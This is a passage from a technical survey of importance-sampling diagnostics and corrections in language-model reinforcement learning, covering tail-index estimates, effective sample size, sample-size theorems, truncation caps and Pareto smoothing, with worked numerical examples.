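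The log-normal model gives a rough idea of what to expect in language model training. A log-normal distribution has finite moments of every order, and its true $k$ is zero. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood to the part of the log-normal that supplies the top 67 of 512 weights nevertheless gives clearly positive values:

| Divergence of a response (nats) | Usable fraction | Fitted $k$ at 512 responses |
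|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | About 0.2 |
| 1 | 13.5% | About 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8% | About 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.005% | About 1.3 |

The fitted k-hat reaches the threshold of 0.63 at around 1.7 nats, where 512 responses have an effective sample size (ESS) of about 16, or 3%. At 1 nat, k-hat would usually stay below the threshold, even though the batch has lost more than 85% of its effective size. ESS therefore reveals ordinary drift earlier. With 100,000 responses, the fitted k-hat at 2 nats would fall from 0.7 to about 0.5, because the larger sample reaches further into the tail, which gradually becomes lighter.

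With the drift that Mao and colleagues measured, this calculation gives a $k$ of about 0.2 for 1,000-token responses and about 1.2 for 10,000-token responses. A $k$ of 1.2 would mean that an average over 512 responses behaves as if the weights had no mean, although they must have one, and that generating a few thousand more responses would not help much.

Both the log-normal model and the fit assume a smooth tail. If a few rare tokens cause most of the drift, the weights jump in size when those tokens appear, and a batch without them has no large weights to fit. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct distributions whose tails look light in small samples but are heavy. In their own applications, which did not include language models, they report seeing this only with very small samples.

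### Tokens, advantages and gradients

A batch of 512 responses with 1,000 tokens each has 512,000 token ratios. The procedure would use the largest 2,146 of them, giving the tail-index estimate a nominal standard error of 0.03. That figure assumes the ratios are independent, but tokens in one response share a context, and an unusual passage can produce several extreme ratios in a row. The estimate is therefore less precise than the nominal standard error implies.

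The journal version adjusts for samples from a Markov chain, in which each draw depends on the previous one. It raises the limit on the number of tail weights from $3\sqrt{n}$ to $3\sqrt{n/R}$, where $R$ is the ratio of the effective to the actual number of draws. If $R$ is a tenth, the tail contains about three times as many weights. This makes the estimate more stable, but the adjustment is designed for one long chain, whereas a training batch contains many separate responses to different prompts. Responses to the same prompt can also have similar weights, so even a response-level fit may have fewer than $M$ independent observations.

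As with ESS, k-hat can differ greatly between token ratios and response weights. A token-level k-hat is relevant to a method that weights tokens separately, but it does not measure the tail of the product of the token ratios.

Training averages the product of the weight, an advantage and a gradient, and the tail of this product can differ from that of the weight alone. Vehtari and colleagues recommend fitting the largest and the most negative values of such a product separately and keeping the larger $k$. In the exponential example, k-hat was 0.67 for the weights, 0.79 for the weights times $x$, and 0.93 for the weights times $x^2$. The true $k$ is 2/3 in all three cases, but the products need larger samples before their averages stabilize. If the system also divides by the sum of the weights, the higher of the product's k-hat and the weights' k-hat is the better guide.

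Multiplying the weights by the advantages takes almost no extra computation. GRPO's advantages cannot exceed about $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ responses, or 2.6 in a group of eight, so they cannot make the far tail heavier, but they can make it lighter if the responses with the largest weights come from groups where every response has the same reward and the advantages are zero. Fitting the positive and negative tails separately also shows whether the extreme products come from responses that training reinforces or discourages.

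Gradients are harder to include because a gradient has billions of coordinates, each with its own tail. One option is to multiply the weight by the length of the response's gradient. No coordinate can be larger than that length, so if the product has a light tail, every weighted coordinate does too. A heavy tail doesn't show which coordinates are affected, and computing the lengths takes extra time.

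### Ordered Policy Optimization

Cho and Xu (2026), in *Ordered Policy Optimization*, bring the tail index into the training of a policy. Their theorem concerns the average of $X = rA$, the ratio times the advantage, over $n$ independent samples from the old policy. Let $\hat{L}$ be this average and $L$ its expected value. If the advantages have enough finite moments, then

$$P\big(|\hat{L} - L| > \epsilon\big) \le \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{n\,\epsilon^2} \ \text{ when } k < \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P\big(|\hat{L} - L| > \epsilon\big) \le \frac{C\,\mathbb{E}|X - L|^3}{n^{3/2}\,\epsilon^3} \ \text{ when } k < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

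where $C$ is a constant. The proof shows that the second or third moment is finite and then applies standard inequalities. For a fixed error $\epsilon$, the bound for $k$ below 1/3 falls faster as $n$ grows. Neither bound limits the size of the moments. In language model training, where response weights have an upper limit, both conditions hold for every learner that satisfies the support condition. The theorem therefore cannot distinguish a reliable update from an unreliable one there, unless someone also estimates the moments.

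The conditions are more informative for policies with continuous actions. Cho and Xu analyze a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. The policy draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean is proportional to the state. Finite variance requires the new policy's action variance to be less than twice the old one's, and also limits how far the mean can move. Finite third moments require the new action variance to be less than 1.5 times the old.

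The example also shows that a fixed clipping range is a poor guide to how heavy the tail is. With $k = 0.49$, most ratios fall outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, yet the estimate has finite variance. No change to the policy could keep every possible ratio inside that range, because the ratio of two different normal densities always reaches extreme values somewhere.

Ordered Policy Optimization (OPO) fixes the tail shape in advance, normally at $k = 0.33$, instead of estimating $k$ during training. It pushes the most extreme ratios in each minibatch towards that shape. For samples with positive advantages it sorts the ratios, and for samples with negative advantages it sorts their inverses. It selects the $M$ largest of each, with $M$ set by the same rule as for k-hat. Each selected ratio gets its own target from the quantiles of the chosen distribution, and a quadratic penalty draws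 the ratio towards that target. All other samples have targets of 0.8 or 1.2, depending on the sign of the advantage.

In a minibatch of 512 where half the samples have positive advantages, OPO assigns special targets to 48 of them. If the tail starts at 1.2, these targets run from 1.2 to about 2.3. OPO therefore lets a few samples change much more than PPO's clipping range would.

Cho and Xu first measured the tails that PPO produces on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator:

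| Task | k-hat under PPO | Correlation between fitted and observed quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Walker2d | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Hopper | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Ant | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Five of the six k-hat values are above 1/2, even though PPO uses clipping. Clipping changes how extreme ratios enter the loss, but the ratios can still become large. The fit is worst where k-hat is highest, so the values near 1 are the least certain.

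OPO changed the tails as intended. The fitted $k$ rose with the chosen value (0.33, 0.49 or 0.70) on all six tasks, though it was usually below that value. At 0.33, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.34. Over five random seeds, OPO was among the strongest methods in the MuJoCo comparison. The 0.33 setting had the highest average score on five tasks, but most differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. On Ant, for example, the scores were 4,822 at 0.33 and 4,678 at 0.70, with standard deviations of more than 800.

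On Atari games, with three seeds per game, the median improvement over PPO was about 63% for OPO and 49% for Simple Policy Optimization (SPO). SPO uses the same kind of quadratic penalty but with one fixed limit for every sample, so this comparison tests OPO's targets fairly directly. Those targets also allow larger changes, so OPO's advantage may not come from the shape of the tail. Testing SPO with a looser fixed limit would help separate the two explanations. Atari also has a finite set of actions, so its ratios are bounded above and OPO's advantage there cannot come from avoiding infinite variance.

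### Evidence from language models

No published language model training run appears to report k-hat. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues call response weights "extremely heavy-tailed", and Huang and colleagues write that they can become heavy-tailed, but both reason from the fact that token ratios are multiplied together, and neither fits a tail index. The thresholds of 0.63 for 512 responses and 0.70 for 2,048 therefore come entirely from statistics research. It is unknown whether k-hat would rise before a training collapse, or earlier than ESS.

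*Advantage Matching* (2026) comes closer to measuring the tail by plotting the smallest, mean and largest response weights over training. The mean departs from one, which the paper attributes to sampling bias caused by a mismatch between the two policies. A mismatch alone would not change the expected mean, which is one for any learner that satisfies the support condition. The recorded probabilities may instead be wrong, or the batches may be too small to contain the rare responses that would bring the mean back to one. A tail fit on the same weights could provide evidence that the batches are too small, but the maximum alone cannot, because it depends on the number of responses as well as the shape of the tail.

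For learned human-preference rewards, the only tail measurements are of the rewards themselves, not of the importance weights that arise when a language model trains on them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* describes a 2024 analysis that applied Hill's estimator to two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and concluded that current reward models are light-tailed in practice. If that holds more widely, multiplying a weight by its reward should have little effect on how heavy the far tail is.

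## When every diagnostic looks healthy and the estimate is wrong

ESS and k-hat can both look healthy when the batch contains none of the responses that should carry most of the weight. A large enough batch would include them, but how large depends on how far the learner has moved from the sampler, and the batch's own weights can be a poor measure of that distance.

### How many responses a batch needs

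Let $D'$ be the KL divergence given by the average of $\log W$ over the learner's responses. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that if $\log W$ is usually close to that average, about $e^{D'}$ draws from the sampler are necessary and sufficient.

Their theorem has two halves. Let $\hat F_n$ be the plain estimate of the average $F$ of some function $f$, let $\bar W_n$ be the average weight of the $n$ draws, and let $P_\pi$ denote probability under the learner. For any $t \ge 0$ and any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

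$$n = e^{D'+t}: \quad \mathbb{E}\,|\hat F_n - F| \le \|f\|\Big(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_\pi(\log W > D' + t/2)}\Big)$$

$$n = e^{D'-t}: \quad P\big(\bar W_n \ge 1-\delta\big) \le e^{-t/2} + \frac{P_\pi(\log W \le D' - t/2)}{1-\delta}$$

Here $\|f\|$ is the root-mean-square value of $f$ under the learner. Both right-hand sides are small once $t$ is large compared with the spread of $\log W$. The lower half concerns the constant function 1, whose plain estimate is the average weight. With too few draws, this average will probably be below 1.

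Self-normalised estimates are always right for the constant function 1, because they divide the sum of the weights by itself. They can still be wrong for other functions. Chatterjee and Diaconis use a function that equals 1 for responses with low weights and 0 for the rest. A batch that is too small probably contains only low-weight responses, in which case the estimate is 1 whatever the true value.

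Their main example amounts to tossing a coin 100 times. The sampler's coin is fair, and the learner's lands heads 70% of the time. A sequence with $x$ heads has weight $1.4^x \times 0.6^{100-x}$, which gives

$$D' = 100\,(0.7\ln 1.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.6) \approx 8.2, \qquad e^{D'} \approx 3{,}700, \qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[W^2] = 1.16^{100} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

The KL rule therefore gives a required sample size of about 3,700 draws, and the variance formula gives 2.8 million. A 1,000-token response reaches the same divergence of 8.2 nats if each token contributes 0.0082 nats. Under the log-normal model, with the drift that Mao and colleagues measured, a response reaches 8.2 nats after about 18,000 tokens.

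The figure of 3,700 is only a rough order of magnitude. Under the learner, $\log W$ has a standard deviation of 3.9 in this example, which corresponds to a factor of almost 50 in either direction. The binomial probabilities show what a sample of a given size is likely to lack:

| Draws | Outcomes | Chance that none appears | Share of the learner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 66 or more heads | 63% | 84% |
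| 3,700 | 69 or more heads | 71% | 63% |
| 1 million | 75 or more heads | 75% | 16% |
| 2.8 million | 76 or more heads | 78% | 11% |

Most samples of 3,700 thus contain none of the outcomes that make up 63% of what the learner would produce. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that explains this. As the problem grows harder, the average weight converges to one if and only if the weight of a learner's draw, divided by $n$, tends to zero. The sample size must therefore be much larger than almost all the weights of the learner's draws, not just larger than their geometric mean, $e^{D'}$.

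Chatterjee and Diaconis present the example as evidence that the variance formula leads to unnecessarily large samples. The formula does count outcomes that hardly matter, since most of the second moment comes from sequences with about 84 or more heads, which the learner produces once in 1,000 attempts and the sampler about once in a trillion. But even 2.8 million draws usually miss outcomes that hold a tenth of the learner's probability, so the formula overstates the required sample size by less than the comparison with 3,700 suggests.

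The sample size from the variance formula can be much more excessive in other cases. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2022) constructs a case with three possible weights. About a tenth of draws have a weight of 10, one in a billion has a weight of a million, and the rest have zero weight. The rare weight accounts for 0.1% of the average weight but 99% of the second moment. The variance formula therefore gives a sample size of about 1,000, while the KL rule gives ten.

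Cérou and colleagues also warn that the theorem's bounds are too loose for practical sample sizes. In the coin example, the upper bound doesn't guarantee an average error below 10% until about 2.5 trillion draws. Sanz-Alonso proves a lower limit that holds for finite samples. For the coins, it implies that with fewer than about 650 draws, such as a batch of 512, there is at least a 50% chance that the average weight exceeds 1.1 or the weighted average of $\log W$ is wrong by more than 1 nat.

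### A small estimated variance

$D'$ is unknown during training, and estimating it from the batch has the same problem. Sanz-Alonso's argument shows that the KL divergence of $n$ normalised weights from equal weights is at most $\log n$. For 512 responses the limit is 6.2 nats, so in the coin example an estimate of $D'$ from those weights would be too low for any batch.

A common alternative is to estimate the variance of the weighted average from the same draws and accept the result once the variance is small:

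$$v_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i^2 f_i^2 - \frac{\hat F_n^2}{n}$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test can pass with too few samples for an accurate estimate. For any tolerance $\epsilon$ and any function with $\|f\| \le 1$, there is a sample size no larger than $\epsilon^{-2}\,2^{1+\epsilon^{-3}}$ at which $v_n$ is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-4\epsilon$. This limit depends only on $\epsilon$ and is the same for every sampler and learner, but the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large.

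The proof divides the possible weights into 1,001 ranges, from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Because the weights average one, there must be at least one range where the tail of the distribution contributes no more than 1/1,001 to that average, so few weights lie beyond that range. A sample about 100 times as large as the weights in that range will then probably contain no weight big enough to push $v_n$ above 0.1, even if much larger weights dominate the true average.

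For a tolerance of 0.1, the limit on the sample size is about $2 \times 10^{303}$, so the theorem does not show that the test fails at sample sizes a training system would use. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether a more reasonable limit exists. They also have no proof for self-normalised versions of the test, which statisticians generally prefer, but they suspect that these have similar problems.

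Their coin example shows the failure at ordinary sample sizes. They estimated the average weight from up to a million draws, and the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the estimated average was far from its true value of 1. In a typical batch of 512 draws, the largest outcome would be about 65 heads, with a weight of 54. The average weight would be about 0.22 and its estimated standard error 0.12, so the true value would be almost seven standard errors away. The estimated variance is small because nearly all the sampled weights are close to zero.

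The ESS of the same batch is only 3.6, which is a clear warning. For the function that always equals 1, $1/\text{ESS} = v_n/\bar W_n^2 + 1/n$, so ESS in effect compares the estimated variance with the square of the average weight, which is also small. ESS therefore still detects the problem when a few moderately large weights appear in place of the very large ones, but not when no large weights appear at all.

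### The largest share of the weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different diagnostic, the share of the total weight that belongs to the largest one:

$$Q_n = \frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad q_n = \mathbb{E}[Q_n]$$

They propose accepting a sample size when $q_n$, the average of $Q_n$ over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the coin example with 512 draws, the largest weight holds nearly half the total on average, so the diagnostic correctly rejects that size. The diagnostic also gave a plausible answer when applied to the computer scientist Donald Knuth's use of importance sampling to count paths that never cross themselves on a 10-by-10 grid. $q_n$ was above 0.2 at 1,000 draws in that problem, fairly small around 10,000 and tiny at 100,000.

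An accurate average weight always implies a small $q_n$. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove the converse only in a special setting, where the sampler and the target both come from multiplying a base distribution by $e^{-\beta H}$, with the same function $H$ but different values of $\beta$. The system must also have no first-order phase transition (an abrupt change of behaviour) between those two values. Language model training does not guarantee either condition.

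They also give a counterexample. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outcomes and the sampler chooses each with equal probability. The learner chooses outcome 10,000 slightly more than half the time and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Outcome 10,000 has a weight of 5,000.5, and every other outcome has a weight of exactly 1/2. A batch of 100 draws misses outcome 10,000 about 99% of the time:

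| Quantity | Batch without outcome 10,000 | Batch with one such draw |
|---|---|---|
| ESS | 100 | 1.02 |
| Largest share of the weight | 1% | 99% |
| Estimated variance of the average weight | 0 | 2,475 |
| Self-normalised estimate of the learner's probability of outcome 10,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Average raw weight | 0.5 | 50.5 |

The true probability of outcome 10,000 is 0.5, so both estimates are badly wrong. In the usual case, however, ESS and the largest share have their best possible values. k-hat does not reveal the problem either, because equal weights have no tail to fit.

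Averaging the largest share over many batches helps only partly. With 100 draws, the average $q_n$ is about 2%, which fails a 1% threshold. With a million outcomes and 1,000 draws, it would be about 0.2% and would pass. A training system also usually gets only one batch from each pair of sampler and learner, so it has a single value of $Q_n$ rather than the average.

### The average weight should be one

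One row of the table does reveal the problem. The raw weights should average 1, but in the usual batch they average 1/2. This check works in language model training because software can compute both normalised probabilities. In many Bayesian problems, the expected average is an unknown constant, so an average of 1/2 would not indicate a problem.

Chatterjee and Diaconis caution that a diagnostic is unlikely to work if it relies on an importance sampling estimate being accurate. The average weight is such an estimate, but its true value is known to be one, so we can compare the two without assuming the estimate is accurate. The size of the shortfall also indicates how much the batch is missing. If a batch contains none of the responses in some set, its expected average weight is roughly one minus the learner's probability of that set. Here the average is about half of what it should be, which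 matches the half of the learner's outcomes that the batch lacks.

ESS is still useful when the average weight is close to one, because it detects weight concentrated in a few responses, while the average mainly detects missing weight. Suppose that in a sample of 3,700 from the coin example, the largest outcome is a single sequence with 69 heads and the other draws are typical. The average weight is then about 0.80, which might pass as noise, but that one sequence holds 54% of the total weight and the ESS is about 3.

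The check is less reliable in small batches because the average weight is noisier. In the log-normal model at 1 nat of divergence, the average has a standard error of 0.11 for 512 responses, 0.32 for 64 and 0.89 for eight. An average of 0.7 is therefore suspicious in a batch of 512 but could easily be noise in a batch of 64. At larger divergences, the standard error depends on large weights that the batch probably lacks, so estimating it from the batch makes the average look more precise than it is.

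Pooling batches reduces the noise. Every weight has an expected value of one, whichever versions of the sampler and learner it compares, so a system can average weights over many training steps even though the policies change. This doesn't hold for responses the learner has already trained on. An update makes some of those responses more likely and others less likely, so their weights may no longer have an expected value of one, as the weights of newly sampled responses do.

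A shortfall can also be mistaken for a useful property of a method. *Advantage Matching* notes that response weights typically shrink with length, and treats this as a built-in preference for concise reasoning. In the log-normal model, the median weight does fall with length. But a few long responses have very large weights, which keep the average at each length at one unless the learner prefers shorter responses. A batch that misses those responses will discount long responses more than the learner's preferences justify.

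### What the average weight misses

A small amount of missing probability causes a large error in the estimate if the missing responses have extreme rewards. Suppose the sampler produces a certain kind of harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the learner produces it once in 100, but the two policies are otherwise identical. About 95% of batches of 512 contain no such response. In those batches every weight is 0.99, so the average weight is 0.99 and the ESS is 512. If the harmful response has a reward of −200 and all others have a reward of 1, the weighted average reward in those batches is 0.99, but the learner's true average reward is −1.01.

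The overall divergence doesn't reveal this either. In this example $D'$ is only 0.036 nats, so $e^{D'}$ is about one draw. Chatterjee and Diaconis's separate theorem for rare events replaces the learner with the learner restricted to the event. The divergence is then 9.2 nats, or about 10,000 draws. Beh and colleagues add the necessary condition that the number of draws times the sampler's probability of the event become large. Here that product is 0.05 for a batch of 512.

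When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in most training on mathematics, missing 1% of the probability can change the average reward by at most 0.01. A learned reward model may have no such limits. GRPO restricts how extreme an advantage can be within a group, but a group without the harmful response provides no training signal against it. None of the language model studies cited here measures how often learned preference rewards produce such cases.

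The check also requires raw weights. Dividing each weight by the batch mean, as verl can do, makes every batch average exactly 1. In the example with 10,000 outcomes, this would turn every 1/2 into 1 and remove the only warning sign. Capping the weights can only lower their average, so an average below 1 may come from the cap rather than from missing responses.

### Text the sampler could never produce

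In all the examples so far, a large enough batch would contain the missing responses. But responses to which the sampler gives zero probability will never appear in a batch of any size, and they violate the support condition. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so exact zeros usually come from how the software samples tokens.

The most common cause is top-p sampling. *Fast Collaborative Inference via Distributed Speculative Decoding* (2025) defines it as keeping the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds $p$, then rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling does the same with a fixed number of tokens. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. With $p = 0.9$, the sampler drops the third token and draws the other two with probabilities of 0.632 and 0.368. If the learner has the same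 model weights but doesn't truncate, the ratio of its probability to the sampler's is 0.95 for both remaining tokens.

When truncation prevents the sampler from producing some tokens, the average ratio converges to the learner's total probability of the tokens that remain. The loss compounds over a response. If truncation removes 0.1% of the learner's probability at each of 1,000 positions, every response weight is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. Because the weights are all equal, ESS is perfect, yet 63% of the responses the learner would write contain at least one token that the sampler never produces. Pooling more data tends to shrink a shortfall caused by a small batch, but it does not shrink one caused by truncation.

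When there is also some drift, token ratios can reveal the missing 0.1% more precisely than response weights. They should also average one, as Li and colleagues point out in their Countdown study, and they vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.045, as in the earlier two-token example, the average of 512,000 token ratios has a standard error of about 0.00006, ignoring dependence between tokens. A 0.1% shortfall in that average would then stand out.

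Both checks fail if the software records the sampler's probabilities from before truncation, as in the TETPO experiments. In the three-token example, each recorded ratio would then be exactly 1. ESS, the average weight and the measured divergence would all look perfect, although the sampler could never produce the third token.

Recomputing the importance weight's denominator in the training software also hides mismatch between the sampling and training engines. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports single runs of mathematics training with a mixture-of-experts model at a lag of one step. The log-ratio variance was 0.00026 with recomputed probabilities and 0.00032 with the sampler's own.

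There are two ways to restore the support condition. *Stale but Stable* turns truncation off during generation so that the sampler can produce every token, but the sampler will then occasionally produce very unlikely tokens, which training may reinforce. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for a large open-weight model, keeps truncation to avoid this. The training system it describes records which tokens the sampler kept at each position and restricts the learner to those tokens. In the three-token example, the learner's probabilities also become 0.632 and 0.368, so both ratios are correctly 1.

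This second method makes the importance weights valid by changing what they estimate to the gradient for a learner limited to the tokens the sampler kept. The batch still provides no evidence about the other tokens. DeepSeek-AI found that combining top-p sampling with this restriction kept the model's language consistent during training. The training included both general tasks scored by a reward model and automatically checked tasks, and the finding does not distinguish between them.

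Turning off truncation guarantees only that each token's probability is above zero. A token with a probability of one in a billion is still absent from almost every batch. The Countdown collapses involved such tokens, which the sampler could produce but almost never did.

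## Truncated importance sampling and its bias

Truncation is a simple way to limit a few dominant weights: it replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. In the earlier batch of eight responses, a cap of 2 reduces the largest weight from 4.0 to 2.0 and its share of the total from a half to a third. This makes the weighted average less noisy but also biased, because the largest weights correct for responses that the sampler produces far too rarely. In statistical theory, the cap can rise with the number of samples so that the bias disappears in large samples. Language model training usually keeps the cap fixed, so the bias remains however many responses the system generates.

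### A cap that grows with the sample

Ionides (2008), in *Truncated Importance Sampling*, recommends a cap proportional to the square root of the sample size. In its usual form, the rule is

$$w_i' = \min\big(w_i,\ \bar w\,\sqrt{n}\big)$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight in the sample. For 512 responses with an average weight of one, the cap is about 23. Language model training can use the known expected average of one instead of $\bar w$, which matters when a batch lacks large weights. In the earlier coin example, a typical batch of 512 had an average weight of 0.22, and using that average would lower the cap to 5.

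The proof treats bias and variance separately. Let $c$ be the cap and $F$ the learner's average of $f$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(W,c)\,f\big] - F = -\sum_{y:\ \pi(y) > c\,\mu(y)} \big(\pi(y) - c\,\mu(y)\big)\,f(y)$$

Only responses with weights above $c$ contribute to this sum. As $c$ rises, the learner's probability of producing such a response tends to zero, and the bias vanishes with it. For the variance, one factor of the squared weight is at most $c$ and the other at most $W$:

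$$\text{Var} \le \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\min(W,c)^2 f^2\big] \le \frac{c}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[W f^2\big] = \frac{c}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f^2\big]$$

This bound is finite even if the raw weights have infinite variance. The error therefore tends to zero if the support condition holds, $f^2$ has a finite average under the learner, and the cap grows without limit but more slowly than $n$. If $f$ lies between −1 and 1, the estimate from a batch of 512 with a cap of 23 has a standard error of at most 0.21.

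Many growth rates satisfy these conditions. For weights with a power-law tail and a tail index $k$ above 1/2, Ionides shows that the best cap grows as $n^k$. Heavier tails need a higher cap because they hold more of the total weight, and cutting them adds more bias. A cap that grows as $n^{1/2}$ is best at $k = 1/2$ and keeps the usual $n^{-1/2}$ error for lighter tails.

A cap that grows more slowly can fail to achieve that rate. In two of his tests, one with normal distributions and one with a model of cholera epidemics, a cap of $n^{0.25}$ produced excessive bias in large samples. For 512 responses, that cap would be about 5, within the range of 2 to 8 used for fixed caps in the training runs described earlier.

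The cap can also be chosen from the data. Ionides estimates the squared bias and the variance at each possible cap and picks the cap with the smallest sum, which did about as well as the square-root cap in his examples. *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) proposes another data-based choice, with guarantees for finite samples. Ionides's bias estimate uses only the sampled weights, so it leaves out any large weights that were not sampled. He acknowledges that the bias is hardest to estimate when the uncapped estimate is unreliable, which is also when truncation helps most.

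### What a fixed cap estimates

With a fixed cap, the plain weighted average converges to

$$\sum_y \min\big(\pi(y),\ c\,\mu(y)\big)\,f(y)$$

The cap effectively limits the learner's probability of a response to $c$ times the sampler's. In the earlier example, where the sampler uses an unusual method in 1% of its responses and the learner in 20%, a cap of 2 counts that method as 2% of the learner's responses. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights raises this only to 2.4%. Using a million responses would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Ionides's cap grows with the batch size, and the bias is zero once the cap reaches 20, the true weight of the unusual responses, at 400 responses.

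The error can be much larger when rewards are unbounded, as with some learned reward models. In the earlier example, the harmful response has a reward of −200, and the learner produces it 100 times as often as the sampler. With a cap of 2, the estimate converges to 0.95, although the learner's true average reward is −1.01. The earlier estimate failed because most batches lacked the harmful response, but here the cap cuts the response's weight from 100 to 2, which hides the problem even in batches that contain it.

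Truncation also brings back part of an error in uncorrected updates, the component that depends on the advantages only through their average. Li and colleagues point out in their Countdown study that exact token ratios cancel this component at each position, and that capping the ratios of rare tokens restores some of it. The restored part lowers the probability of the capped tokens where the expected advantage is positive, which moves the learner back towards the sampler, and it moves the learner further away where the expected advantage is negative. Subtracting a group's mean reward doesn't prevent this, because the expected advantage is still positive in text that leads towards a correct answer and negative in text that follows a mistake.

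Fixed caps were common in reinforcement learning before language models. V-trace, part of a 2018 system for training game-playing agents, caps the ratio at each step and, as a result, provably evaluates a policy between the sampler and the learner. An earlier algorithm, ACER, adds a term that compensates for what the cap removes. Li and colleagues note that this term covers every possible action. It therefore needs an estimated value for each one, which GRPO doesn't compute.

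### Effective sample size after truncation

Truncation raises the ESS even though it adds bias. Suppose the weights are log-normal with mean one and log variance $v = 1$, which corresponds to a divergence of 0.5 nats. The average weight after truncation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(W,c)\big] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln c - v/2}{\sqrt v}\right) + c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln c + v/2}{\sqrt v}\right)\right]$$

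where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a cap of 2 this is 0.577 + 2 × 0.116, or about 0.81, so 19% of the learner's probability is missing. The second moment falls from 2.72 to 1.04, and the ESS fraction rises from 0.37 to 0.63. Ionides's cap for 512 responses leaves an average weight of 0.999 and an ESS fraction of 0.38.

The gap widens as the sampler and the learner move apart:

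| Divergence (nats) | ESS, no cap | Responses above 2 | Average weight, cap of 2 | ESS, cap of 2 | Average weight, cap of 23 | ESS, cap of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 12% | 0.81 | 63% | 0.999 | 38% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 12% | 0.65 | 49% | 0.97 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 9% | 0.43 | 33% | 0.83 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 4% | 0.16 | 12% | 0.39 | 3% |

At 2 nats, ESS calculated after applying a cap of 2 would be 33%, while the true figure is below 2% and the cap has removed more than half of the learner's probability. The capped ESS fraction also can't fall below the average capped weight divided by $c$, because no capped weight exceeds $c$. If the cap were close to zero, nearly every weight would equal it and the ESS would be close to 100%, but the result would be an unweighted average of the sampler's responses.

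The share of capped responses is a poor substitute. As the divergence grows from 0.5 to 5 nats, this share falls from 12% to 4% because most responses have tiny weights, while the learner's probability of producing a response above the cap rises from 42% to 91%. *Training Inference Mismatch*, from the documentation of the Swift training framework, lists the share among its logged metrics, along with ESS and the average weight. The average is more informative when recorded both before and after truncation, since the difference is the weight that the cap removed from that batch.

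### Pareto smoothing compared with truncation

Truncation sets every weight above the cap to the same value. Pareto smoothing instead replaces the largest weights with values spread along the Pareto tail fitted to estimate k-hat, up to the largest raw weight, so the response with the largest weight still counts for more than the one with the second largest.

In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari and colleagues compared smoothing with Ionides's truncation on an exponential target with a rate of 1. They used six exponential samplers with rates from 1.3 to 10 (true $k$ from 0.23 to 0.9) and ran 1,000 simulations of each setting, with sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. Smoothing always had a lower root-mean-square error than raw weights. It also had a lower error than truncation, except at intermediate sample sizes with a sampler rate of 2, where truncation was slightly better. At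 that sampler rate, $k = 1/2$, and the best possible growth rate for the truncation threshold under Ionides's theory is the square root of the sample size.

The advantage of smoothing grows with $k$, because bias becomes the largest part of truncation's error. At $k = 0.7$, halving the error takes about 10 times as many samples with smoothing and about 25 times as many with truncation. The usual standard error, which measures only variance, becomes too small once $k$ exceeds 0.5 for truncation and about 0.7 for smoothing.

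This test favours smoothing because the weights follow an exact Pareto distribution, which is the shape that smoothing fits. Response weights may not follow that distribution, particularly when a few rare tokens cause most of the drift. Smoothing also needs enough large weights to fit the curve, so it can't be used within a group of eight responses, whereas a cap can be applied to a single weight.

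### Token caps against engine mismatch

Language model developers adopted truncation mainly to deal with engine mismatch. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed capping the ratio of a token's probability in the training software to its probability in the generation software, both calculated with the same model weights. The capped ratio multiplies PPO's usual loss, and PPO's own clipping handles policy lag separately. Within weeks, open-source training frameworks including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL had added the method.

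In their main test, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on 32 graphics processors, and the capped version outperformed ordinary training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results from more settings in a lecture on the same work, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, the largest gap in a token's probability was about 0.4 with the normal sampler and about 1.0 with an 8-bit one. Only the capped ratio worked consistently among the corrections they compared in this setting. Uncapped ratios amplified the noise in the gradient and made training unstable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gaps were relatively small, the cap didn't always help but did no harm.

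The cap also made faster generation practical. Generation took about 70% of the training time for the 32-billion-parameter model. An 8-bit sampler with the cap matched a 16-bit sampler with the cap and outperformed one without it.

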